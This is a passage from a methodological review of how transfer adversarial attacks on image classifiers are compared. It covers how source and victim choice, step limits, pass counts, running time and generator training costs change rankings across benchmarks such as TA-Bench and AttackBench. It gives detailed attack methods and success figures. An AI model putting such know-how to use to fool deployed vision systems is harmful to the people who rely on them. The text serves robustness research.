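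### Rankings that depend on the victims

Yu and colleagues tested whether conclusions from convolutional networks hold for other kinds of network, because earlier papers had mostly used convolutional networks as both sources and victims. They compared 12 attacks on 5,000 images that all the sources classified correctly. The 18 victims were four convolutional networks, seven transformers, four spiking networks and three dynamic networks. The dynamic networks first classify a reduced copy of the image, then process smaller regions if their confidence is low.

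Their clearest reversal involves SGM and LinBP, which both change how gradients pass back through ResNet-50. SGM gives more weight to gradients that travel along the skip connections, and LinBP ignores some nonlinear layers on the way back. The group averages below are recalculated from the results for individual models, excluding the source model.

| Measure | SGM | LinBP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 convolutional victims | 70.8% | 80.0% |
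| 4 spiking victims | 68.7% | 82.9% |
| 7 transformer victims | 16.3% | 11.4% |
| 3 dynamic victims | 23.6% | 23.3% |
| Average number of the 18 models fooled | 7.74 | 8.29 |
| Images that fool the 18 models' combined output | 21.62% | 13.44% |
| Images that fool all 18 models | 1.22% | 0.52% |

LinBP beats SGM on all seven convolutional and spiking victims, but SGM beats LinBP on all seven transformers. Testing only one of these groups would hide the fact that the better attack depends on the victim.

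The last three rows are summary measures that Yu and colleagues propose for future comparisons, and they also differ on which attack is best. LinBP fools more models on average, but SGM more often fools a combined classifier that averages the outputs of all 18 models, and more often fools every model with a single image. Which measure matters depends on the attacker. Someone who gains from each model fooled should care about the average. Fooling every model is the strictest measure, and it matters when the attacker has one attempt and doesn't know which model will receive the image.

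The ranking of other pairs of attacks also depends on the source and victim models. With convolutional sources, the attack IR beats the momentum attack on convolutional and transformer victims but loses to it on spiking and dynamic ones. TI, which optimises a perturbation to stay effective under small shifts of the image, generally transfers better than PGD from ResNet-50 to transformers, but it transfers worse than PGD when the source is also a transformer.

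Yu and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated transferability, but their results do not support their abstract's absolute claim that no single example transfers to all popular models. The best attack, DI, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing gradients. With ViT-B/16 as its source, it fooled all 18 models on 5.56% of images. This rate is very low, but it depends on the number and variety of models, since adding a victim can lower it but not raise it.

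### TA-Bench and the choice of baseline

In the same year, Li and colleagues tested whether an attack's apparent advantage holds when the source model changes and the starting point is stronger. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, includes more than 30 methods. Ten models serve as both sources and victims: five convolutional networks, four transformers and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. Another fifteen models serve only as victims. In the main tests, each per-input attack runs for 100 steps with a budget of 8/255. The attacker knows the victim's training data, but not its architecture, its parameters or how it resizes and crops images.

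If $R_{sv}$ is the success rate with source *s* and victim *v*, the average for one source over *n* models is

$$\bar{R}_s = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{v \neq s} R_{sv}$$

Li and colleagues report this figure for each source, the mean over all sources, and the best and worst source for each attack.

Which attack did better depended on the source model. FIA and NAA both disturb the source's intermediate features but estimate the importance of those features differently. With the plain iterated attack as the starting point for both, FIA did better on VGG-19 and on ResNet-50, where it scored 31.5% to NAA's 29.7%. NAA did better on the other eight sources, often by a wide margin, and averaged 27.4% over all ten against FIA's 19.9%. ResNet-50 and VGG-19 are traditional choices of source, so researchers who tested only those two could easily have recommended the method that was weaker on average.

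A stronger baseline then removed NAA's advantage. Li and colleagues searched combinations of random noise, resizing, shifting, patch dropping and momentum, and found one with an average success rate of 57.6% over the ten sources, compared with 8.4% for the plain iterated attack. Adding NAA to that combination gave 57.4%. NAA more than triples the plain attack's success rate, but most of that gain seems to be available from simpler changes.

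The same comparison casts doubt on DRA, which fine-tunes the source so that its gradients push images away from the distribution of normal ones. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DRA combined with the momentum attack averages 86.4%, the highest among the model-related attacks. With ResNet-50 as the source in TA-Bench, DRA raises the plain iterated attack from 12.2% to 51.5% but lowers the strong combination from 64.3% to 48.9%. DRA may be more useful at the larger budget of 16/255 that Wang and colleagues use, but their table doesn't include a version of DRA with stronger input changes, so we can't tell from it.

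TA-Bench also includes attack generators, all trained with ResNet-152 as the source. The best, GAPF, has an average success rate of 47.1%, while the strong per-input combination reaches 68.9% from the same source. TTP averages only 22.1%, but it is a targeted attack and TA-Bench counts any wrong label as a success.

### What the attacker starts with

A source model is one of several resources that an attacker may have, and comparisons can go wrong when two attackers begin with different resources. Suya and colleagues classify black-box attacks by four assumptions:

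| Assumption | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Query access | none before the final attempt, or interactive queries |
| Feedback | predicted label only, scores for the top few labels, or scores for all labels |
| Quality of data | no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the distribution of the victim's training data |
| Quantity of data | too little or enough to train useful models |

An attacker who downloads a pretrained classifier may have no data of their own, but still benefits from the data it was trained on. Suya and colleagues therefore judge the quality of such an attacker's data by the classifier's training set.

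Feedback matters only if the attacker can send queries, so the scheme has 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for half of them, including every case in which the attacker has plenty of data that overlaps only partly or not at all with the victim's. The researchers consider this situation common in practice, because an attacker can usually collect somewhat similar images but rarely the victim's own data.

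An attack that uses more information can be weaker than one that uses less. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack, a random search that normally uses scores for all labels, to a victim that returns only the top label and its score. The adapted attack easily beat the previous best method for that setting, but an older attack that uses only the label beat the adapted one at most query limits. Anyone who proposes an attack for a well-informed attacker should therefore also test methods that need less information.

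The opposite mistake is to give only the new attack the extra information. ODS-RGF uses four source models to choose promising directions, then queries the victim to estimate its gradient. Its developers compared it with the ordinary Square Attack, which uses no source models. Suya and colleagues repeated the comparison but gave the Square Attack the same four models. Their version, Hybrid-Square, first tries examples built on those models and runs the Square Attack only on images where those examples fail against the victim.

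| Attack | Uses the four source models | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF seems to need almost 50% fewer queries than the original baseline, with a slightly lower success rate. But it needs more than ten times as many queries as a baseline that uses the same information, and it succeeds less often.

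Hybrid-Square probably saves most of its queries through the transfer step. If each image left over after that step still needed about 2,317 queries, an average of 117 would mean that only about 5% of images were left over. The result convincingly corrects the original comparison, but the 117 average depends on how well the four source models match the victim. With poorly matched sources, more images would go on to the search, which uses many queries.

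### Do a few queries improve a transfer attack?

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) examined how the choice of source and victim models affects the comparison of attacks that combine several source models with a small number of queries. Such an attack builds an example on a weighted set of source models, sends it to the victim, and uses the response to adjust the weights before trying again. The eight published methods it lists used between 3 and 20 source models in their original tests, so their reported success rates were measured under very different conditions.

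TransferBench covers 17 settings on the datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The source models resemble the victim in design in homogeneous settings and come from other model families in heterogeneous ones. In another group of settings, the sources resemble the victim in design, but the victim has been trained to resist attacks. All methods have the same query budget, and the baselines include attacks that use no feedback and a naive average that weights all sources equally.

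Brau and colleagues found that the choice of sources mattered more than the algorithm. Success was high with homogeneous sources and dropped sharply with sources from other families, and they attribute most of the published gains to similarity between source and victim. Adjusting the weights after each response brought little or no benefit and never improved on the naive average. An attacker who used queries only to check whether an example had worked did better than one who used them to refine the attack.

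Queries can still help in such an attack, because each one allows another attempt. If an attacker prepares five different examples and each has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 83% of the time. Comparing five refined attempts with a single unrefined one would make refinement look more effective than it is, because extra attempts raise the success rate on their own. The baseline with equal weights and the same number of queries removes the advantage of extra attempts.

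Some query attacks are effective without a source model. The Square Attack succeeded on every image in the experiment by Suya and colleagues, though it needed thousands of queries. TransferBench concerns methods that are claimed to have high success after only a few queries, and its results suggest that the success of those methods depends mainly on the source models.

### What a full matrix shows, and what it costs

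A complete record has a matrix of success rates for each attack, with one row for each source and one column for each victim. A row shows which victims the examples from one source fool, and a column shows whether a victim is fragile in general or only when the source resembles it. The diagonal holds the white-box rates, where the source and victim are the same model, which readers can leave out of any average.

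Leaving out the diagonal creates a smaller problem of its own, as the results for SGM in TA-Bench illustrate. From ResNet-50 it averages 68.0%, and from ViT-B 71.2%. The first average includes ViT-B as a victim but not ResNet-50, and the second does the reverse. On the eight victims common to both, the averages are 70.1% and 71.4%, so more than half of the apparent advantage disappears. The individual entries are more informative than either pair of averages:

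| Victim | SGM from ResNet-50 | SGM from ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 92.1% | 63.6% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 70.6% | 62.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| DeiT-B | 52.4% | 71.2% |
| BEiT-B | 63.2% | 84.4% |
| Swin-B | 52.3% | 76.7% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 61.3% | 74.1% |

ResNet-50 is the better source against all four convolutional victims, and ViT-B is better against the other four. Li and colleagues recommend transformers as sources in general, which is reasonable for an attacker who considers all eight victims equally likely. An attacker who expects an older convolutional network should choose ResNet-50. With the matrix, readers can weight the victims by how likely they think each one is, instead of accepting the experimenter's mix.

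For per-input optimisation, adding a source usually takes much more computation than adding a victim. Running one attack for 100 steps on 5,000 images with each of ten sources takes at least five million forward passes and five million backward passes. Testing each source's examples on the other nine models takes 450,000 forward passes, and Li and colleagues' fifteen additional victims add 750,000. These counts give only a rough idea of the computation because models differ in size. The number of source-victim pairs also grows quickly as models are added. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) covers 48 ImageNet models, and pairing each one as a source with every other as a victim would give 2,256 pairs.

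Attack generators and methods that retrain the source can take even more compute, because each new source may require another round of training. TA-Bench tests its four methods for training source models on ResNet-50 alone. Other rows have gaps because a method needs a particular architecture. PNA, for example, changes the gradients that pass through attention layers, and Li and colleagues run it on four transformers. With the worst of those sources, PNA averages 68.5%, which they call the best worst-case result of any method. The strong combination without PNA averages 41.4% with its worst source, Inception-v3, but PNA can't run on that model. On the four transformers that both can use, the combination's lowest average is 54.8%, so PNA's lead shrinks from 27 points to about 14.

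## Does the same number of steps mean the same effort?

Attacks that run for the same number of steps can take very different amounts of effort. A step is one update of the image, and some attacks do far more computation than others before each update. Many papers give every attack the same step limit to equalise effort, but this can also stop one attack while it is still improving and leave another running long after it has stopped improving.

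### One gradient or many

The momentum attack, MI-FGSM, and a later variant, VMI-FGSM, do different amounts of work per step. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, both build untargeted examples on ResNet-50 in ten steps. The average success rate over the thirteen models is 38.3% for MI-FGSM and 52.7% for VMI-FGSM. When ResNet-50 is excluded, the averages are 33.1% and 48.8%.

MI-FGSM computes one gradient per step and adds it to a running total of the earlier ones:

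$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla L(x_t)}{\lVert \nabla L(x_t) \rVert_1}$$

The factor μ sets how much of the earlier total carries over, and the division puts every gradient on the same scale. The sign of $g_{t+1}$ then replaces the sign of the gradient in the iterated formula. VMI-FGSM does the same, but first adds a correction to the gradient:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla L(x')\big] - \nabla L(x)$$

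The first term is the average gradient at points *x′* near the image, which the attack estimates from *N* random neighbours. When the attack adds *V*(*x*) to ∇*L*(*x*), the gradient at the image cancels out and only the neighbours' average remains. A direction that works at many nearby points probably depends less on details specific to the source model.

Ten steps of VMI-FGSM therefore need at least 10*N* gradients per image, while ten steps of MI-FGSM need ten. With five neighbours, VMI-FGSM would need at least 50, and with twenty, at least 200. Wang and colleagues give the settings of individual attacks only in their published code, and the table that includes both attacks does not list these gradient counts.

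Other attacks in that table follow a similar pattern. EMI-FGSM and SMI-FGRM, which also combine gradients from several sampled points at each step, average 54.7% and 53.9%. The plain iterated attack and four variants that compute one gradient per step average between 27.7% and 44.7%. But extra gradients don't guarantee a better result. VA-I-FGSM computes additional gradients for other classes and averages only 32.3%.

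MI-FGSM would probably not catch up if it ran for 200 steps. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, found that momentum attacks converge within ten steps, after which more steps do not improve transfer and can reduce it. Sampling neighbours therefore seems a better use of extra gradients than taking more steps, though another attack might make better use of the same number of gradients.

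Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this with five attacks that alter the image before computing gradients. VT, the technique behind VMI-FGSM, adds random noise, SI rescales the pixel values, and Admix mixes in images from other classes. The other two are the shifting attack TI and the resizing attack DI. By default, VT, SI and Admix use several altered copies at each step, and their developers had compared them with DI and TI running on one copy each. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gave all five the same number. With ResNet-50 as the source, five copies and 50 steps, the untargeted success rates were:

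| Attack | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI (2019) | 69.8% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| TI (2019) | 63.0% | 96.9% | 96.1% |
| SI (2020) | 61.8% | 93.8% | 85.6% |
| VT (2021) | 67.1% | 95.4% | 92.5% |
| Admix (2021) | 53.4% | 86.7% | 83.5% |

DI, one of the two oldest attacks in the group, does best on all three victims, and Admix, one of the two newest, does worst. All five improved when the number of copies rose from one to five to twenty, and DI and TI kept their advantage throughout. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues think DI benefits because its copies are more varied. Its alterations changed the model's top logit by 0.23 on their measure, while the changes from the other four attacks were between −0.035 and 0.0017.

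This test compares only the core idea of each attack, because Zhao, Zhang and colleagues removed any other techniques the attack normally includes. It therefore doesn't show that DI beats the published version of Admix. Admix's developers had only compared Admix combined with SI against SI alone, which can't show whether Admix is better than SI.

Targeted attacks also differ in how much computation each step takes. SU needs two forward passes per step, one for the whole image and one for the crop. SI, Admix and EMI need at least five, according to *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), the paper that introduced SU. Over 300 steps, SU needs 600 passes and each of the other three needs at least 1,500. Everywhere runs 3,000 images through the source model over the same number of steps.

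### Why a short limit hurts targeted attacks

For years, researchers stopped targeted transfer attacks after 20 steps or fewer, as they did with untargeted ones. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that untargeted attacks converge quickly but targeted ones need many more steps. They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 images, each with its own target label, and combined momentum with DI and TI. They compared three losses: cross-entropy, a more elaborate loss named Po+Trip, and the negative of the target class's logit. These are the targeted success rates with ResNet-50 as the source:

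| Victim and loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121, Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| DenseNet-121, logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| VGG-16, Po+Trip | 18.8% | 34.2% | 34.4% |
| VGG-16, logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |

On DenseNet-121, the logit loss leads cross-entropy by 2.4 points after 20 steps and by 29.9 points after 300. Someone who compared them only at 20 steps could reasonably conclude that the choice of loss hardly matters.

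A low step limit can also reverse a ranking. When Zhao, Liu and Larson built examples on several models at once and tested them on a victim of similar design, the Po+Trip loss had an average success rate of 56.8% after 20 steps, compared with 51.6% for cross-entropy. After 100 steps, cross-entropy led 87.7% to 84.4%.

They explain the advantage of the logit loss by its gradient. If $z_t$ is the logit of the target class and $p_t$ the probability the source model assigns to it, then

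$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = -1 + p_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

As the attack succeeds on the source model, the target-class probability $p_t$ approaches 1 and the cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero. The logit gradient stays the same, so an attack using the logit loss keeps raising the target logit.

Small gradients can't be the whole explanation, because the momentum step rescales every gradient and the attack uses only the sign of each entry. A gradient a hundred times smaller would give the same update unless parts of it were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The direction of the update probably matters too. Cross-entropy also falls when the logits of competing classes fall, so part of the search goes into lowering those logits on the source model, whereas the logit loss falls only when the target class's logit rises.

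More steps don't make up for a poor source model. With VGG-16 as the source and ResNet-50 as the victim, an attack using cross-entropy loss succeeds on 0.7% of images after 20 steps and 0.6% after 300. The logit loss does better, but reaches only 11.2%.

The low step limit had encouraged researchers to think that targeted transfer required extra networks trained for each target class. Zhao, Liu and Larson compared their 300-step logit attack with one such method, the generator TTP, which takes no steps at attack time. With ResNet-50 as the only source, TTP had slightly higher success rates, 79.6% against 75.9% on DenseNet-121 and 78.6% against 72.5% on VGG-16. With four ResNets as sources, the logit attack had the higher rates, 99.4% against 92.9% on DenseNet-121 and 97.7% against 89.6% on VGG-16.

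Wang and colleagues follow the convention of running untargeted attacks for ten steps and targeted attacks for 300. This is much fairer to the targeted goal than a common limit of 20, but it doesn't guarantee that every attack converges. On DenseNet-121, the logit attack gained 9.2 points between steps 100 and 300, so it may not have converged by step 300. Ten steps may also be too few for some untargeted attacks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran momentum attacks for ten steps but used 50 for attacks that alter the image, disturb intermediate features or change the source model.

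### Counting passes

Counting forward and backward passes captures much of the work that a step count misses. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) used this count in *AttackBench* to compare 102 implementations of 20 white-box, gradient-based attacks. They ran only untargeted tests, on five CIFAR-10 classifiers and four ImageNet classifiers, most of them defended.

AttackBench puts each model inside a wrapper, a layer of code that intercepts every call the attack makes to the model. The wrapper counts forward and backward passes separately for each image and requires no change to the attack's code. An attack can use at most 2,000 passes per image, which is enough for 1,000 steps if each step takes one forward and one backward pass. An attack that computes two gradients per step reaches the limit in fewer steps.

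When an image reaches the limit, the wrapper starts returning a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running without crashing but gets no new information. The wrapper also records the successful example with the smallest change, because some implementations return their last attempt even if an earlier one was better.

Some attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model, while others need a budget, a limit on the size of the change, before they start. To compare the two kinds, AttackBench searches for the smallest budget at which a fixed-budget attack succeeds. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has an upper and a lower bound, then repeatedly tests the midpoint. The search's ten rounds share the 2,000 passes, so each round has about 100 ordinary steps.

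AttackBench then scores each attack over a range of budgets. Let $\rho_i(\varepsilon)$ be the share of images that the model still classifies correctly when attack *i* has budget ε. The area under this curve is

$$A_i = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_i(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

A smaller area means a stronger attack. For comparison, Cinà and colleagues construct an ideal attack by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any tested attack found. Its area is $A_*$, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which it fools the model on every image. If ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, the optimality score is

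$$\xi_i = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_i}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}$$

Suppose a model has 90% accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ is 8 on the scale of pixel values. An attack that never succeeds leaves an area of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and scores 0. If the ideal attack has an area of 2.4 and the tested attack 3.6, the score is (7.2 − 3.6) / (7.2 − 2.4), or 75%. The final ranking uses the average score over all the models for a dataset.

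When the limit is on how much each pixel value can change, the best attack on both datasets is APGD_t, which targets several wrong classes in turn and scores 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. σ-zero is best when the limit is on the number of changed values, with 98.4% and 99.8%. None of the attacks ranked first uses a fixed step size.

No attack reaches 100%, but the ideal attack has an unfair advantage. On CIFAR-10, it combines the results of 33 implementations with a cap on each pixel value, which together could use up to 66,000 passes per image. Scores also depend on which attacks are in the pool, since adding a stronger one can improve the ideal attack and lower the other attacks' scores.

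The most surprising differences are between implementations of the same attack. On CIFAR-10, when the limit is on the sum of all changes, the developers' code for APGD, an attack that adapts its step size as it runs, scores 90.9%. The version in the library Art scores about 26%, because it starts the attack from five random points instead of one and uses up its passes before the search reaches small budgets. On ImageNet, when the limit is on the change to each pixel value, the version in the library AdvLib scores 97% and the developers' code only 39.1%. These two versions use different default losses.

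Cinà and colleagues ran most attacks with their default settings, so a low score may be due more to poor settings than to a weak attack. They also say they found five programming errors, but they describe only three. The original code for the BB attack crashes if some images are still classified correctly after initialisation, TorchAttacks' version of DeepFool can fail on batches because of an indexing error, and Foolbox's version of FMN can crash while limiting the number of changed values. They report 815 experiments, although the runs they itemise add up to 650.

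### The case for equal time

Suya and colleagues object to comparing attacks after a fixed number of steps because an attacker has no reason to stop there. An attacker with a few hours wants the attack that succeeds most often in that time. They recommend running attacks until their success rates level off and, when the amount of computation matters, comparing them at equal running time.

One study tested eleven variants of the iterated attack in targeted mode against the network DenseNet-201. It first ran each variant for 100 steps, instead of the 40 common in earlier work, and then gave each one 30 minutes per batch of images.

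After 100 steps, SMI-FGSM, which uses spatial relationships between gradients to steady its updates, was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with DI. But MIDI-FGSM ran each step nearly twice as fast, so it was ahead when both attacks had the same amount of time. MIDI-FGSM's success rate was under 20% at 40 steps, but with more steps it reached nearly 80% in less time than Admix-FGSM took to complete 40.

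The result is a strong argument against comparing attacks at the same number of steps, but a weaker one for measuring effort by running time rather than by passes through the model. If SMI-FGSM is slower because it computes more gradients per step, giving each attack the same number of passes would also have corrected the comparison.

Measured time also depends on many things besides the attack, and batch size can change which attack is faster. Two attacks in AttackBench, BIM from Foolbox and PDPGD from AdvLib, each used just under 2,000 passes per image on CIFAR-10. With batches of 128 images, BIM took 692.3 seconds and PDPGD took 284.6. When Cinà and colleagues processed one image at a time, BIM was faster, at 10.2 seconds against 12.4. The two pairs of times come from different tests, so only the order within each pair is comparable.

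The budget search is a likely cause. BIM needs a budget, and after the first round of the search, the images in a batch need different budgets. Only AdvLib can give each image its own budget in attacks like BIM, so Foolbox probably has to split the batch and loses the benefit of processing many images together. PDPGD looks for the smallest change directly, so it doesn't need the search.

Comparing times from different papers is even riskier. Zhao, Liu and Larson report about three seconds per image for 300 steps, in batches of 20, on an Nvidia P100 graphics card. The paper that introduced SU reports 2.3 seconds, presumably also per image, for an attack that adds SU to the same three techniques and needs two forward passes per step instead of one. Adding SU can't have made the attack faster, so the difference must come from the hardware, image size or code.

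Suya and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of measure have merits, and say they chose total time because running times are hard to standardise across hardware. That difficulty also makes their 30 minutes hard to reproduce, because another laboratory would need the same card, batch size and code to give each attack the same opportunity.

Pass counts are easier to reproduce, but they are also an incomplete measure of effort. AttackBench gives forward and backward passes equal weight, although they need different amounts of arithmetic. VFGA, an attack that changes few pixel values, averages 388 forward passes and only 18 backward passes on CIFAR-10, so its total is hard to compare with the total for an attack that uses equal numbers of each. A pass through a large network also takes more computation than one through a small network, and the count excludes work done outside the model. Some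 papers on language models count FLOPs or calls to the victim model instead.

### Success at every step

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps, so that readers can see more than the one step count an experimenter chose. Their own curves show that this choice can change which attack ranks higher. With Inception-v3 as the source, they compared MI with NI, which moves along the accumulated gradient before computing the next one. NI was better only at the beginning of a run of up to 100 steps, so a ten-step test would favour it but a much longer one would not.

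They traced the problem to how far back NI's accumulated gradient reaches. A version named PI works the same way, except that it looks ahead using only the most recent gradient. Success fell as they raised the number of past gradients from 1 to 100. The curve showed a weakness in NI that would not have appeared in a comparison at ten steps.

Curves also show that an attack can run too long. Suya and colleagues ran SMIMI-FGSM, a combined momentum attack, against an adversarially trained Inception-v3. Its untargeted success peaked after about ten steps, while the loss on the source model kept rising until the end of the run. In a targeted attack against DenseNet-201, its success rose from about 75% at 40 steps to about 85% with more steps. So the same attack needed very different step limits for different goals and victims.

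An attacker who can't query the victim can't see this curve and has to choose the number of steps in advance. Success on the source model doesn't help with that choice, because it reaches 100% almost immediately, while success on the victim may still be low. Suya and colleagues also advise against relying on the source model's loss, and leave a better stopping rule to future work. Reporting only the peak of each curve therefore assumes knowledge that such an attacker doesn't have, unless the experimenter chose the number of steps using other models.

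Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also advise giving similar attacks the same settings, as they did with the five copies. They match settings within each category of attack, so effort still differs between categories. In their final comparison, MI computes 10 gradients per image, while DI computes 250, one for each of five copies at each of 50 steps. On DenseNet-121, DI succeeds on 99.0% of images and MI on 85.7%, but DI uses 25 times as many gradients.

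## What does an attack pay for before it meets its first input?

Pass counts and running times per image leave out any work the attacker did before the first image arrived. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) noted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that an attack generator takes extra time to train but can then produce any number of adversarial examples with little computation. The fixed cost is the computation the attacker does once, and the per-input cost is the computation repeated for every image. The fixed cost is almost nothing for someone who downloads a classifier and runs an iterated attack on it. For someone who trains a separate generator for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it can be about a year and a half of computing on one graphics card.

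### The items in the ledger

Before attacking, someone may have to collect images, obtain or retrain a source model, train one or more generators, and try out settings until the attack works. Some of these costs recur for each source model or target class. For an experimenter who prepares an attack on *m* source models, the fixed cost is roughly

$$F = D + U + m\,(R + kG)$$

Here *D* is the cost of collecting data and *U* the cost of tuning, including failed runs. *R* is the cost of obtaining or retraining one source model, *G* the cost of training one generator, and *k* the number of generators for each source model. *D* is hard to convert into GPU hours, so listing the number of images separately is more useful.

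The designs differ most in *k*. An ordinary iterated attack has *k* = 0, and an untargeted generator such as LTP has *k* = 1. A targeted attack that must be able to reach *K* classes can have any *k* from 1 to *K*.

### One generator for each target class

TTP, the targeted generator by Naseer and colleagues, has *k* = *K*, because each of its generators can aim at only one class. To train one, they take a batch of ordinary images and a batch of images from the target class. The generator alters each ordinary image and also a copy of it that has been randomly rotated, cropped or recoloured. A pretrained network, whose parameters stay frozen, then processes the altered images and the target images, and training makes its outputs for the two groups as similar as possible. The loss has three terms:

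$$L_G = L + L^{aug} + L^{sim}, \qquad L = D_{KL}(P' \,\|\, Q) + D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P')$$

*P′* is the frozen network's outputs on altered images and *Q* is its outputs on target images, both converted to probabilities. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Its value depends on the order of the distributions, so the loss adds the values for both orders. $L^{aug}$ is the same sum for the altered copies. $L^{sim}$ compares the similarities within each batch, so that the altered images relate to their copies as the target images relate to one another.

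Naseer and colleagues chose this loss because class boundaries vary from model to model, and they expected the overall look of a class to transfer better. To train the generator with this loss, an attacker needs examples of the target class (1,300 in their experiments) as well as other images (50,000). The other images don't need labels and can be paintings, which worked nearly as well as photographs.

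They trained each generator for 20 epochs, or passes through the training images, which comes to a million image presentations. Each presentation takes two forward passes through the generator and three through the frozen network. Training for one target class therefore takes about two million forward and two million backward passes through the generator, plus three million forward and two million backward passes through the frozen network. The frozen network has fewer backward passes because no gradient needs to flow back from the target images. After training, attacking a new image takes one forward pass through the generator.

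Each new target class or source model requires training a new generator. The paper's main comparison has nine combinations of source model and training images, with ten target classes each, so it needs 90 generators. An attacker can save some of this work by stopping training early. In one test, a TTP generator trained for a single epoch beat two older designs trained for 20 epochs.

### One generator for many classes

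*Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) reduced the number of generators by making the target class an input. In this design, called C-GSP, a small network turns the chosen class into a vector, which the generator combines with its features of the image. Training uses randomly picked images and target classes, and minimises the source model's cross-entropy loss for the chosen class. The output passes through ε · tanh, which always lies between −ε and ε, so the perturbation stays within the budget without clipping.

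For a test with eight target classes, they trained one network, while CD-AP, an earlier generator, needed eight networks. But success falls as one network covers more classes, so they trained 20 networks for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 50 classes each. They grouped classes that the source model treats as dissimilar, because similar classes in one group interfered with each other during training.

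Yang and colleagues also compare the cost per image. If $t_F$ and $t_B$ are the times for a forward and a backward pass through the source model, and $t_G$ is the time for a forward pass through the generator, then

$$T_{iterated} = M\,(t_F + t_B), \qquad T_{generator} = t_G$$

where *M* is the number of steps. They report these approximate times:

| Attack | Steps | Source: Inception-v3 | Source: ResNet-152 |
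|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 10 | 130 ms | 185 ms |
| Momentum with resizing (DI) | 20 | 260 ms | 370 ms |
| Logit loss | 300 | 3,900 ms | 5,550 ms |
| C-GSP | none | 15 ms | 10 ms |

With Inception-v3 as the source, the generator is about nine times as fast as the 10-step attack and 260 times as fast as the 300-step one. The times for iterated attacks are exactly 13 or 18.5 milliseconds per step, so Yang and colleagues may have calculated the longer ones from the formula instead of measuring them. The generator's time also depends on the source model, which is odd because the generator no longer uses that model after training. A difference in image size could explain this.

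These times cover only the per-input cost. Yang and colleagues describe the training of generators as time-consuming but don't say how long theirs took. They do show what the attacker gains from more training data, using Inception-v3 as the source. The averages are recalculated over the three victims they tested:

| Training images | Number | Average targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 78.3% |
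| MS-COCO, everyday scenes | 82,000 | 68.6% |
| Comic-book images | 50,000 | 61.6% |

The number of images and their content both change here, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Still, an attacker with about a fifteenth of the images loses only about ten points, which suggests that a much smaller *D* can be acceptable.

### Any target from an example image

C-GSP can aim only at classes it saw in training. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Any Target Can be Offense*, tried to remove this limit with GAKer, a generator that takes an example image of the target instead of a class label. A frozen network extracts the features of the example, and the generator mixes them into its own features of the image under attack. The loss is

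$$L = d\big(F(x'),\, F(x_t)\big) + \alpha\, d\big(F(\delta),\, F(x_t)\big)$$

where *F* is the frozen network, *x′* the adversarial example, *δ* the perturbation alone and $x_t$ the example of the target. The distance *d* is one minus the cosine similarity, so it depends on the direction of the feature vectors and not their length. The weight α is 0.5. No class label appears in the loss, so an attacker can supply an image of a class that was absent from training.

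Sun and colleagues trained GAKer for 20 epochs with 325 target images from each of 200 ImageNet classes. At attack time, it needs one pass through the generator and one through the frozen network to extract the target's features. The attacker can store those features for later images.

GAKer can target every class after one training run, but it works better on the classes used in training. With ResNet-50 as the source, its average targeted success rate on the seven other models is 53.3% for the 200 training classes and 12.8% for the remaining 800. C-GSP, trained on the same 200 classes, reaches about 0.1% on the others, so GAKer clearly learns something that generalizes. But an attacker who cares about one of those 800 classes would have good reason to retrain with it included, which adds to the computation needed before the first attack.

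### Hours of training

Sun and colleagues estimate how long each design would take to cover all 1,000 classes on one Nvidia 4090 graphics card. They also include ESMA, another generator that handles many classes.

| Design | Trainings | Hours per training | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 1,000 | 13.1 | 13,100 |
| ESMA | 5 | 136 | 680 |
| C-GSP | 5 | 74 | 370 |
| GAKer | 1 | 132 | 132 |

They conclude that GAKer needs about 1% of TTP's training time, which holds for an attacker who wants to target all 1,000 classes. Training TTP generators for ten classes would take 131 hours, almost the same as training GAKer, and training one for a single class would take 13.1 hours.

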